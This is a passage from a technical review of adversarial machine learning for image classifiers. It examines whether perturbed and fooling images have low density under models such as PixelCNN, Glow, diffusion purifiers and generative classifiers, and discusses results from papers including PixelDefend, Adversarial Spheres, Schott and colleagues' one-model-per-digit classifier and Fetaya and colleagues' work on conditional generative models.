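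This is good evidence that perturbed images leave the surface, but rather weak evidence that leaving it distinguishes them from randomly altered images. With the typeface held fixed, the FONTS surface has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so a random direction would have 99.6% of its length perpendicular to it. For the 50-dimensional approximation on EMNIST, it would have 97%. The perturbations could also be as large as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 grey levels, nearly ten times the usual limit for colour photographs.

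*GeoDetect* (2026) looks for the same effect in the internal representation of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to points in a shared space. Perturbed images had more of their energy in directions of that space along which clean images vary little. This seems more useful for detection than a right angle in pixel space, because it takes into account how clean images vary. But it doesn't establish that p(x) is low, because a change that is tiny in pixels can be very large in the network's representation.

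### Errors on the surface itself

Contrived images can lie on the data manifold. Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Spheres* with the 500-dimensional problem mentioned above. The data lie on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere a point is on. The density is uniform over both spheres, so no point on them has a low density.

After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random test points. A search restricted to the spheres still found points that the network misclassified. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest misclassified point found was 0.18, compared with about 1.41 between two random points.

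Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit on how far errors can be from typical points, for any classifier on this dataset. In high dimensions, most of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, wherever its poles are placed. Errors are farthest from typical points when they form a cap around a pole, but a cap with even a small share of the area reaches nearly to the equator. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate, n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this distance is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10.

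On the spheres Gilmer and colleagues conclude that no identifying characteristic separates an adversarial error from any other error. If photographs behaved the same way, the first premise of the 2014 argument would fail outright. There are several reasons to doubt that they do:

- Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so nearly every direction runs along the surface. If photographs have around 20 dimensions out of 3,072, nearly every direction leads off it.
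- The effect needs many dimensions. Below 100, the search found no errors on the spheres at all.
- On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the digits does not force errors to be that close.

The errors are avoidable on the spheres too. A network with quadratic units, which suit the problem, learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that gives a near-perfect classifier from a modest amount of data. The method works because random points on the inner sphere are all roughly √2 apart, while those on the outer sphere are farther apart.

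Stutz and colleagues looked for on-surface errors in more realistic data. They required the image's true label to stay the same, since a classifier is right to change its answer when a 5 becomes a real 6. Such images exist, but they were considerably harder to find than ordinary perturbed ones. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8, whereas ordinary perturbations look like noise. As the classifier trained on more data and its test error fell, on-surface errors became rarer, while ordinary perturbations worked about as well as before. Stutz and colleagues therefore regard on-surface errors as plain failures to generalize. This seems right, at least for the datasets where they could check the surface, and a low p(x) has no obvious role in exposing such failures.

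### Photographs, and images meant to pass for them

The simplest errors on the data manifold occur without an attacker. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier that Salvatore and colleagues examined is 94.78% accurate, so it mislabels 522 of the 10,000 test photographs, which all come from the same source as the training images. A density threshold that rejects 1% of the test photographs could catch at most 100 of the 522 errors.

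Some attackers also try to make altered images look like unaltered photographs, either by recolouring parts of a picture or by changing it with a diffusion model, which can generate very realistic pictures. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell the difference. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

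| Kind of alteration | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Share that fooled the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | −0.52 | 0.59 | 8% |
| SemanticAdv (colour) | −1.06 | 0.92 | 14% |
| ACA (diffusion) | −1.16 | 0.72 | 43% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | −1.39 | 1.00 | 45% |
| cAdv (colour) | −1.67 | 0.92 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | −1.69 | 1.03 | 92% |

On average, people rated all six kinds of altered image as modified. Fazlija and colleagues had decided to count altered and real images as equivalent if their mean ratings differed by no more than 0.2, and the smallest difference was 1.1. The two kinds that looked most real also fooled the classifier least often. With only six kinds, this is suggestive at most, but it is consistent with errors being harder to find among realistic images.

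The result is limited evidence for the manifold premise. The participants knew they were looking for modifications, and the classifier had been trained to resist small perturbations, so the alterations probably had to be larger than usual. The mean rating is also a poor guide to the best individual images. And an image that looks edited doesn't necessarily have low density. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated the AdvPP images +0.50 on average and marked only 29% of them as modified, so an automatic detector can miss what people notice.

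Blur, distortion and partial covering are a further problem for the premise, because ordinary photographs contain all three. Purification defences use a generative model to move an input towards higher density before the classifier sees it. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *NAPPure* that these defences typically assume that perturbed images deviate from the manifold. With a standard purification method, accuracy on traffic signs averaged only 43.2% against these three kinds of change, compared with 70.8% for a version that also estimated the blur, distortion or covering. Nan and colleagues attribute the difference to the standard method's assumption that a perturbation is a small amount added to each pixel. But a blurred sign may simply be a normal photograph, in which case it is already on the manifold.

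The premise that contrived images lie off the data manifold is only weakly true of perturbed images. The usual small, noise-like perturbations do move an image off the manifold, but so does almost any other small change, and how much the density falls depends on the noise level. With more effort, an attacker can find errors on the manifold or much closer to it.

### Static and regular patterns

The case that contrived images lie off the data manifold is much stronger for fooling images that look like static. In the noisy-surface model with σ = 8, an image of uniformly random pixel values has a log density about 131,000 nats below that of a flat mid-grey image, assuming the grey image lies on the surface. This drop is about 85 times the drop for a perturbed photograph.

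Classifiers also readily make confident errors off the data manifold. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a network trained on MNIST 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, and it assigned a probability above 0.5 to some digit for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. This is an extreme test, because about two thirds of the noise values fall outside the range of valid pixels, but a CIFAR-10 network did almost as badly on noise images the size of its inputs. A radial basis function network, whose confidence drops with distance from the examples it has learned, made no such errors when trained on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models built from linear parts behave reasonably only on "a very thin manifold encompassing the training data".

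Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the region of pixel space that a classifier confidently assigns to a label. They started from uniform noise and adjusted each image until the classifier's confidence in the label passed 90%. The resulting images still looked like noise. About 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions carried a substantial share of the variation among them, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class.

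Some of this gap probably comes from the method, since uniform noise varies equally in all directions and the search ended close to where it began for ordinary classifiers. Even so, a small change to typical static is enough to make an ordinary classifier confidently label it "cat". The gap also shrinks for classifiers trained to resist perturbations. The most robust ones averaged about 250 dimensions, and for a few of their labels the search produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer. A high-confidence image made against such a classifier could therefore be fairly close to real photographs, while noise-like images that fool ordinary classifiers are off the manifold in every sense.

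It is harder to tell whether the regular patterns from 2014 lie off the data manifold. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute their structure to the search method, not to any special ability of such patterns to fool a network. Neither they nor Nguyen and colleagues measured how far the patterns are from real photographs. The retrained ImageNet network learned to recognize most new patterns, so they differ from photographs in some consistent way. But this is evidence about the ratio between the density of patterns and the density of photographs, and p(x) itself could still be high for these patterns.

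The patterns look unlike most ImageNet photographs, but they share large smooth areas and repeated shapes with some of them, such as pictures of fabrics, screens and printed designs. Most of the patterns probably lie outside the region where photographs are common, but no measurement here shows how far outside they lie or how low the true density is there.

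## What density models assign to contrived images

Nobody knows the true density at a contrived image, but a trained model assigns a score to any image, which researchers can compare with the scores of real photographs. The best evidence that contrived images score low comes from perturbed photographs.

### Perturbed photographs under a PixelCNN

In *PixelDefend*, Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and used it to score test images in which they had perturbed each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. The perturbations targeted a ResNet, a common type of classifier, which labelled 92% of the clean test images correctly. The PixelCNN had no information about the ResNet or the attacks.

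To decide whether a score is unusually low, they ranked it among the scores of the N training images:

p-value = (1 + number of training images with p(xᵢ) ≤ p(x′)) / (N + 1)

With 50,000 training images, a new image x′ that scores at least as high as only 499 of them gets a p-value of 500/50,001, or about 1%. If x′ comes from the same source as the training images, every rank is equally likely, so a cut-off at 1% wrongly flags about 1% of normal inputs. This assumes that the PixelCNN scores new photographs much like the ones it trained on. The p-values of clean test images were close to uniform, which supports this assumption.

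The table compares the shift in p-values with the damage to the classifier. BIM repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that alters the label.

| Perturbation, up to 8 levels | Accuracy of the ResNet | P-values under the PixelCNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | close to uniform |
| Random noise | 87% | strongly shifted towards 0 |
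| Fast gradient sign | 15% | strongly shifted towards 0 |
| BIM | 0% | strongly shifted towards 0 |
| DeepFool | 6% | clearly shifted, but less |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | clearly shifted, but less |

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) confirmed the basic result in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, using another PixelCNN that averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test set. A threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension flagged 1% of natural images and 99.7% of images that an ordinary attack had perturbed by up to 8 levels. The third premise of the 2014 argument therefore holds up very well for attacks that ignore the density model.

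### Harmless noise scores low too

The table also shows little relation between how much a perturbation lowers the density and how much it lowers accuracy. Random noise barely reduces the ResNet's accuracy but shifts the p-values a lot, while Carlini–Wagner perturbations destroy its accuracy but shift the p-values less.

Song and colleagues found that 175 of 10,000 clean test images scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 9,874 after they added random noise of up to 8 levels. The ResNet still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, so a detector that rejected everything above 4.5 would discard at least 8,604 noisy images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

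Noise is so easy to detect because it takes many bits to describe. The noise here took 17 equally likely whole-number values, from −8 to 8, so even someone who had the original photograph would need log₂ 17, or 4.09, bits per value to describe it. Apart from a small correction for values cut off at 0 or 255, no model can average fewer than 4.09 bits per dimension on such images. Clean test images averaged about 3.0 under this PixelCNN. The gap is at least 1.09 bits per dimension, or 3,350 bits per image, and would exist whether the noise came from an attacker or a low-quality camera.

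So the PixelCNN detects added noise but cannot tell whether it was meant to deceive. Song and colleagues propose that perturbed images fool classifiers mainly because they lie in regions where the classifier had few training examples. But noisy images lie in such regions too, and the classifier still classifies most of them correctly.

They reply with a hypothetical ResNet, modified to return a random label whenever an image scores 4.5 bits per dimension or more. By their estimate, it would still get 90.6% of clean test images right, but only 11.0% of the noisy ones. One therefore can't tell the two classifiers apart using clean data, and the ordinary ResNet's tolerance of noise must come from its design and training method. This is a good argument that the training data do not determine how a classifier behaves at low density. It supports caution there but doesn't explain why a classifier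 that handles thousands of random directions fails in the adversarial one.

### Purification

If perturbed images have low density, a purification defence can try to repair them instead of rejecting them. PixelDefend replaces the input x with the image x\* that solves

maximize p(x\*) subject to |x\*ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

The limit ε keeps the picture recognizable. For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set it to 16 levels, twice the size of the perturbations above. An exact solution would take far too much computation, and a standard gradient-based optimizer usually made the images less likely, so they used a greedy method. It goes through the image row by row and replaces each colour value with whichever value within 16 levels of the input has the highest probability under the PixelCNN, given the values already chosen. The resulting images scored better than the perturbed ones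 but worse than clean ones.

| Perturbation, up to 8 levels | ResNet alone | With PixelDefend | With PixelDefend and adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Random noise | 87% | 83% | 87% |
| Fast gradient sign | 15% | 46% | 70% |
| BIM | 0% | 46% | 70% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 80% | 81% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 78% | 80% |

The paper's headline claim was an improvement from 32% to 70% against the strongest attack. The best earlier defence, adversarial training on images perturbed with BIM, scored 32%. PixelDefend reached 70% when combined with a weaker form of adversarial training, and 46% with an ordinary ResNet. That weaker training scored 0% on its own. The version in the last column also leaves an image unchanged if it already scores well enough. Song and colleagues chose that cut-off knowing which attacks they would test, so this version is not fully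 independent of the attack.

Purification worked best against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the two attacks that shifted the density least. This is probably because they make smaller changes, which are easier to undo.

Detection by density depends on the attacker ignoring the density model. Song and colleagues expected that images able to fool both the density model and the classifier would be hard to find, since the two networks are trained separately, and their own attempts to find such images failed. But Uesato and colleagues showed that images chosen to take the density model into account can fool the classifier and still score higher under the density model than the natural photographs they came from. The threshold that had caught 99.7% of ordinary perturbed images caught none of these. Uesato and colleagues also re-measured PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at under 10%, compared with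 75% when they repeated the original kind of test.

These results refute the third premise as a general claim about contrived images. They don't show whether the PixelCNN overestimates the density of such images or whether their true density is higher. The second explanation is plausible because a real photograph contains sensor noise and fine detail, so a slightly altered version could easily be more probable than the original. In either case, a rule that rejects images with low density will accept the contrived image.

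### Noise-like fooling images

Fooling images differ much more from photographs than perturbed images do, so one might expect every density model to reject them. For static, this follows almost directly from the counting argument above, which shows that a uniformly random image has practically no chance of scoring 5 bits per dimension or fewer under any model.

Measurements confirm that density models can assign very low density to random images. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave them an average of 15.77 bits per dimension, against 3.46 for test photographs. Higher values mean lower density, so the model gave random images far lower density than a uniform distribution would, at 8.00. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) tested PixelCNN++, a refined version of PixelCNN, on several kinds of synthetic image.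 With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the model's density separated Gaussian noise from normal images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00.

The result was very different for Rademacher noise, in which every value is one of two extremes, chosen at random. The AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, so the model assigned this noise about the same likelihood as photographs of animals and vehicles.

The counting argument allows this. There are only 2^3,072 two-valued images of this size, so a model could in principle give every one of them a score of 1 bit per dimension. The design of PixelCNN++ may also help. It represents the distribution of each value with smooth bell-shaped curves, and it adds the probability in the tails below 0 and above 255 to those two values. If the predicted distribution is very wide, 0 and 255 therefore get high probability. This explanation is a guess, but the measurement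 shows that an image can look like static to a person without having a low density under the model.

### Regular patterns

A model can often predict most of a repetitive image from part of it. The extreme case is an image with a single colour. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 Glow model gave a uniform grey image 0.589 bits per dimension. That is 2.87 fewer than a typical test photograph, which makes the grey image about 2^8,820 times more likely under the model. The same architecture trained on FashionMNIST gave an all-black image 0.339 bits per dimension. Density models often assign high density to simple images, including ordinary photographs from other datasets.

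Some simple patterns score low. Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Shaken, and Stirred*, trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored single-colour images. PNG compresses all of these to nearly the same length, yet their log-likelihoods ran from about −20,000 to about 0, depending on the colour. If these are natural logarithms, the low end corresponds to 9.4 bits per dimension, which is worse than the score of any normal photograph. Perhaps the training images rarely contained large areas of certain colours. For images made of repeating colour sequences, compressed lengths differed by a factor of about 100 while log-likelihoods hardly changed. A pattern's compressed length under a general-purpose program is therefore a poor guide to its density under a model of photographs.

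Synthetic blobs, which have clear outlines, are somewhat closer to the 2014 patterns than single-colour images are. Hendrycks and colleagues used PixelCNN++ density to detect such blobs and got an AUROC of 0.93, which means the model gave most blobs a lower density than most photographs.

A pattern could receive a higher or lower density than a typical photograph, depending on how many of its values lie at unexpected edges. As a made-up example, suppose a model uses 0.6 bits for each value inside a smooth area and 10 bits for each value at an unexpected edge. If a fifth of the values lie at edges, the average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5 bits per dimension, below the 3.0 of a typical photograph. If a third of them do, the average is 3.7, and a strict threshold might reject the image. A pattern whose edges repeat predictably would take fewer bits, provided the model detects the repetition.

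None of these studies scored the images that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved in 2014, so any conclusion about them is an inference. The noise-like images very probably get low densities, since evolution started from random noise and nothing in the search rewarded smoothness. The regular patterns probably cover a wide range, and some may well score above typical photographs. That possibility is a problem for the 2014 proposal, because the regular patterns were more successful than the noise-like images at fooling networks trained on ImageNet. These studies also used images of 32 by 32 pixels, while AlexNet takes much larger ones, which adds to the uncertainty.

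### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced PixelCNN as the usual tool for purification. The standard method adds a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to drown out a small perturbation, then runs the diffusion model in reverse to remove the noise. The usual justification is still about density. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) write in *NADD* that the reverse process pushes images towards denser regions, which are less likely to contain adversarial images. Their method uses more noise than its predecessors and steers the output towards a set distance from the input, chosen to keep the content without restoring the perturbation. With this method, a classifier correctly labelled 44.23% of ImageNet images under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with perturbations of up to 4 levels, which was 2.07 percentage points better than the previous best.

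Figures of this kind have tended to fall in later evaluations. DiffPure, the 2022 method that made diffusion purification popular, was first reported to reach 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Two later evaluations found about 46%, and a third, which controlled for the method's randomness, found 16.8%.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, recount these figures and investigate what purification does. They first checked whether it brings a perturbed image closer to the clean original. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8 levels, the purified image was on average 3.4 times as far from the original as the perturbed image had been. Structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. As a group, the purified images resembled clean images more than the perturbed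 ones had, but across different versions of the method, a closer resemblance did not reliably go with higher accuracy.

Much of the apparent protection came from randomness. The diffusion model adds fresh random noise each time it runs, so an attack prepared against one run often fails on the next. Yuezhang and Wei therefore also measured accuracy with the noise held fixed, so that each attack was tested on the same function it was prepared against.

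| Dataset and perturbation | Clean images, noise fixed | Attacked, noise free to vary | Attacked, noise fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 levels | 85.8% | 71.9% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, up to 4 levels | 68.5% | 63.7% | 29.5% |

Fixing the noise gives the attacker knowledge that a real attacker would normally lack, so 23.7% is a pessimistic estimate of accuracy in practice. But it does show how much purification contributes without randomness. Researchers often try to account for randomness by averaging over many runs when they prepare the attack, but this only lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 59.3%. The NADD method is also random, so part of its 44.23% could come from randomness too.

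The protection that remains with fixed noise comes from compression. To measure it, Yuezhang and Wei purified a clean image and a slightly perturbed copy with the same random noise, then divided the distance between the results by the distance between the inputs. A ratio of 0.2 means that a fifth of the perturbation's size is left, which is often too little to change the label. When they increased the diffusion from 10 steps to 150, the ratio fell from 0.55 to 0.20 and accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 35.3%. Two other ways of running the model fell on the same curve of accuracy against ratio.

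A Gaussian example explains where the compression comes from. Suppose that clean images vary with variance σ² along some direction, and that one purification step moves the image by h times the gradient of the log-density. The step multiplies any deviation from the mean along that direction by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.5, each step halves the deviation in a direction with variance 1, so a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. In a direction with variance 100, 95% remains. Purification thus removes changes that lead off the data manifold and mostly keeps changes along it. This fits the finding that small perturbations leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. It also implies that errors on the manifold would survive.

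The explanation supports part of the 2014 argument, because the density does seem to fall steeply as an ordinary perturbation moves an image off the manifold. But the method uses only the slope of the log-density around an image, not whether p(x) is low, so it doesn't support using a threshold on p(x).

### Testing a batch of images

Some recent detectors judge images in batches rather than one at a time. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. It compares features that the classifier computes just before its final layer, and does not estimate p(x). The test uses two properties of these features: how widely they spread across the batch, and how each image's features change when small Gaussian noise is added to its pixels. To set the threshold, the method pools the batch with the reference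 set and reshuffles the two many times, which limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

The table gives results for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10.

| Batch | Perturbation | Share of batches flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 images, all perturbed | up to 4 levels | 100% |
| 10 images, all perturbed with the test in view | up to 4 levels | 81.8% |
| 20 images, all perturbed with the test in view | up to 4 levels | 99.8% |
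| 50 images, 40% perturbed | up to 4 levels | 90.0% |
| 50 images, 20% perturbed | up to 4 levels | 35.0% |
| 50 images, all clean | none | 3.8% |
| 1,000 images, 10% perturbed | up to 8 levels | 96.1% |
| 1,000 images, 1% perturbed | up to 8 levels | 6.7% |

The second and third rows are the most encouraging, because PixelDefend failed against attackers who knew about the test. An attacker can disguise a single image, but making a whole batch look normal seems to be much harder. In a separate comparison, with an attack designed to evade each detector, a recent detector for single images caught 0% of the perturbed images, while USAD flagged 44.8% of batches of 50. Zhou and colleagues also note that a detector that uses diffusion models to judge single images is vulnerable to attacks that take the diffusion model into account.

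The test works poorly when only a small share of the images are perturbed. At 1%, the share of batches it flags is barely above its false-alarm limit, even with 1,000 images per batch. A detector for single images also has trouble at this level, because a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms among 1,000 images, when only 10 of the images are perturbed.

Like the PixelCNN, USAD detects that images differ from the clean data, but not whether the difference is meant to deceive. Zhou and colleagues checked this with CIFAR-10.1, a set of ordinary photographs that differs slightly from CIFAR-10. Used separately, the two parts of the test flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of these harmless batches, above the intended 5%. When they raised the thresholds until only 1% of the harmless batches were flagged, both parts still caught more than 99% of fully perturbed batches at 4 levels.

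## Classifiers built on the joint density

PixelDefend took the label from one network and the density from another. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had suggested something different in 2014, a single model of p(x, y) that supplies both. A *generative classifier* uses such a model to pick labels, in four steps:

1. During training, fit a density p(x|y) to the images of each label. One network can cover all the labels if it takes the label as an extra input.
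2. Estimate p(y) from how often each label occurs.
3. For a new image, compute log p(x|y) + log p(y), which equals log p(x, y), for every label in turn.
4. Pick the label with the highest value.

The classifier computes its confidence in each label by exponentiating these values and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a photograph scores −10,600 bits with "cat", −10,607 with "dog" and −10,690 with "truck". The seven-bit gap between "cat" and "dog" is a factor of 128, so the confidence in "cat" is 128/129, or 99.2%. As before, p(x) cancels, so a low density does not reduce this confidence.

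A joint model could therefore help against contrived images in two ways. Comparing p(x|y) across labels might be harder to fool than an ordinary classifier, or a separate check for low p(x) might catch the images that fool the comparison. Only the second uses low density to detect these images, so good results from the first don't show that low density can expose them.

### The marginal test and the joint test

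Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built generative classifiers from variational autoencoders and added tests for rejecting images. Their *marginal test* rejects x if

−log p(x) > δ

where δ is the average of −log p(x) over the training images plus some multiple of its standard deviation. Their *joint test*, which they call "logit" detection, rejects x if

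−log p(x, y\*) > δ(y\*)

where y\* is the label that the classifier picked, and the threshold comes from the training images with that label. A third test uses no density. It rejects an image if its label probabilities differ too much from the average for training images with the same label.

The joint test is meant to catch a picture of a cat that the classifier has labelled "dog". Li and colleagues argue that under a perfect model, such a picture would either be ambiguous or have an unusually low joint density with "dog". With a single threshold for all labels, the joint test would be nearly the same as the marginal one, since the two scores differ by at most log C. Separate thresholds for each label can matter if, say, photographs of airplanes normally score much higher than photographs of frogs. An image labelled "airplane" that scores like a typical frog would then fail the test.

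On MNIST, all the classifiers labelled more than 98% of clean digits correctly. With perturbations of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, one strong attack reduced the accuracy of the four generative classifiers to between 2% and 9%. Ordinary classifiers generally did worse. The density tests worked well for perturbations of about 0.3 or more, where the distortion is easy to see. They allowed 5% false alarms on clean training data, and the attacker didn't know about them.

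The purely generative versions classified fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so Li and colleagues used an easier task for photographs, telling airplanes from frogs. On this task the generative classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy on clean images and again resisted perturbation better than ordinary classifiers. But the marginal and joint tests failed to detect perturbations of 0.1, or about 26 grey levels, although these were visible and often changed the predicted label. Li and colleagues suspect that their models, which score an image by its squared error at each pixel, are a poor fit for photographs. Detection on the full ten-class CIFAR-10 was much better when they modelled the density of an ordinary classifier's features instead of the density of pixels.

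One of their models has a density for images but predicts the label directly from the image and the hidden variable, so the marginal p(x) drops out of its label probabilities. It was easier to fool than the fully generative classifiers, yet the marginal and joint tests worked well on it. So the fully generative classifiers' higher accuracy probably comes from the comparison across labels, while p(x) helps only when it is tested separately.

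### One model per digit

The strongest evidence for the 2014 proposal comes from *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), in which Schott, Rauber and colleagues trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. To classify an image, they search each autoencoder's hidden space for the point that best explains the image, starting from the best of 8,000 random points and then taking 50 steps of gradient descent. This gives an approximate log-likelihood ℓ(y) for each digit y, which depends mostly on the squared distance between the image and the closest image that digit's autoencoder can produce.

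The confidence in label y is

p(y|x) = ( exp(αℓ(y)) + η ) / Σ ( exp(αℓ(c)) + η )

where the sum runs over all ten labels c, α is a scaling factor and η is a small positive constant. Without η, this would be the usual formula, and p(x) would cancel. With η, the confidence falls towards 1/10 for every label when all the likelihoods are small. Schott and colleagues set η so that the median confidence on clean test digits was 0.9. If only one label contributes, this means that its scaled likelihood is 80 times η. An image whose best scaled likelihood merely equals η would get a confidence of 2/11, or 18%.

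The formula has the same form as Meinke and Hein's discounted confidence, except that the outside density is a constant instead of u(x). It therefore implements the argument from low density quite directly, though it scales the likelihoods and uses a constant chosen to suit real digits.

Schott and colleagues then tried to produce fooling images by adjusting random noise until the confidence in a chosen digit reached 90%. An ordinary network and one trained on perturbed images both gave high confidence to unrecognizable images. Schott and colleagues report that their model made no confident predictions outside the region of real digits, so an image has to look roughly like a one to reach 90% as a "1". Adding η to the ordinary networks did not help. The protection thus seems to need both a good density for each digit and a term like η that lowers the confidence when all ten densities are small.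 This is a success for low density, although on a very simple dataset.

Their results on perturbed digits, by contrast, do not depend on η, because adding the same constant to every label's score cannot change which label scores highest. The table gives accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks they tried. For the last column, they first turned every pixel fully black or white.

| Limit on the perturbation | Ordinary network | Trained on perturbed images | One model per digit | One model per digit, black and white |
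| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Total distance of 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| 0.3 per pixel | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

The autoencoders did very well when the limit was on total distance or the number of pixels changed, but badly when it was on the change per pixel. The black-and-white step probably accounts for most of the 77% in the last column, since an ordinary network with the same step got 64%. Many of the perturbed digits that fooled the autoencoders looked to people like something between two digits, so some of these errors are arguably reasonable.

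Generative training alone does not give this robustness, as Goodfellow and colleagues had already found with a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can classify digits without a separate classifier on top. It mislabelled 0.88% of clean MNIST digits and 97.5% of digits perturbed with the fast gradient sign method by 0.25 per pixel. They left open whether another form of generative training might help. Schott and colleagues' model probably benefits from its close link to distance, since a small change to an image changes its distance from each digit only slightly. They used this to prove that, on average, no perturbation smaller than 0.69 in total distance can change the label.

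### A near-perfect model with undetectable errors

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, prove that no joint model can be good enough to guarantee that its errors have low density. Gilmer and colleagues' work on concentric spheres had left this open, because a joint model might still assign a low density to the points it misclassifies.

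The counterexample has two equally common labels in d dimensions. Label 0 has nearly all of its probability in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ, and a small share λ₁ in the ball inside the shell. Label 1 has nearly all of its probability in a shell between radius 2 and radius 3, and a much smaller share λ₂ in the same inner ball. The model matches the distribution of label 1 exactly, but spreads the probability of label 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

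In high dimensions, this mistake hardly matters on average. With d = 500 and Δ = 0.1, the inner ball takes up about one part in 5 × 10²⁰ of the larger ball, so an even spread looks almost exactly like the thin shell. But it also removes nearly all of label 0's probability from the inner ball. At any point there, the true and modelled probabilities of label 0 are

true: λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂)

model: 1 / (1 + λ₂(1 + Δ)^d)

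If λ₁ is 0.001 and λ₂ is 0.00001, the true probability is 99% and the model's is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The KL divergence between the data and the model is still below 0.05 nats in both directions.

Nearly half of all data points belong to label 0 and lie in the thin shell, where the model classifies them correctly. Moving one inward by about 0.1 puts it in the inner ball. The right label is still 0, but the model now assigns label 1 with near certainty. The model's density at the new point is about 5 × 10¹⁵ times higher than at the old one, so no test for low density would reject it. The true density also rises, so even a perfect p(x) would not help.

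Fetaya and colleagues show that, in high enough dimensions, the same construction works for any closeness between model and data, any confidence in the error and any size of perturbation. This rules out a general guarantee of robustness. The result doesn't show that photographs have this geometry, and a joint model could still be robust on particular data. Schott and colleagues' model, for example, was robust on some kinds of perturbed digits.

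### The label is worth only a few bits

The rest of Fetaya and colleagues' paper examines models trained on real images, mostly versions of Glow with a separate Gaussian for each label. Their explanation for the problems they found starts with the training objective, which splits into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

A model that ignores the label and gives all C labels equal probability adds only log C to the joint loss for the label term (3.32 bits with ten labels), a tiny fraction of the total, but a confident wrong label can add any number of bits. Training on the joint likelihood therefore puts little pressure on a model to learn the labels well and some pressure to spread probability across them.

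To get useful classifiers, Fetaya and colleagues had to give the labels extra weight during training. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glow | likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Glow | extra weight on labels | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| PixelCNN++ | likelihood only | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | extra weight on labels | 85.8% | 3.34 |

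Glow's log-likelihood worsened by 0.07 bits per dimension, or 215 bits per image, in exchange for more accurate labels. PixelCNN++'s worsened by about 890 bits per image. Knowing the label perfectly could save at most 3.32 bits per image, so both models lost far more likelihood than better labels could recover.

The same arithmetic undermines the joint test. For the correct label to have a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough that its log-density exceeds that of every other label by

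log C + log((1 − δ)/δ)

With ten labels and δ = 0.00001, Fetaya and colleagues put the difference in log joint density between two labels at about 6 in base-10 logarithms, or about 14 nats (20 bits). A model can therefore assign 99.999% probability to "cat" even though changing the label to "dog" lowers the log joint density by only about 20 bits.

Density varies widely among real photographs. The Glow model with extra weight on labels averaged 3.54 bits per dimension, but more than a fifth of the real test images scored above 4.0, at least 1,400 bits per image worse than average. When Fetaya and colleagues paired each test image with its most likely wrong label, the joint densities covered almost the same range as with the right label. A picture of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" therefore does not have an unusually low joint density, so the reasoning behind the joint test fails for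 models like these.

### Images between two classes

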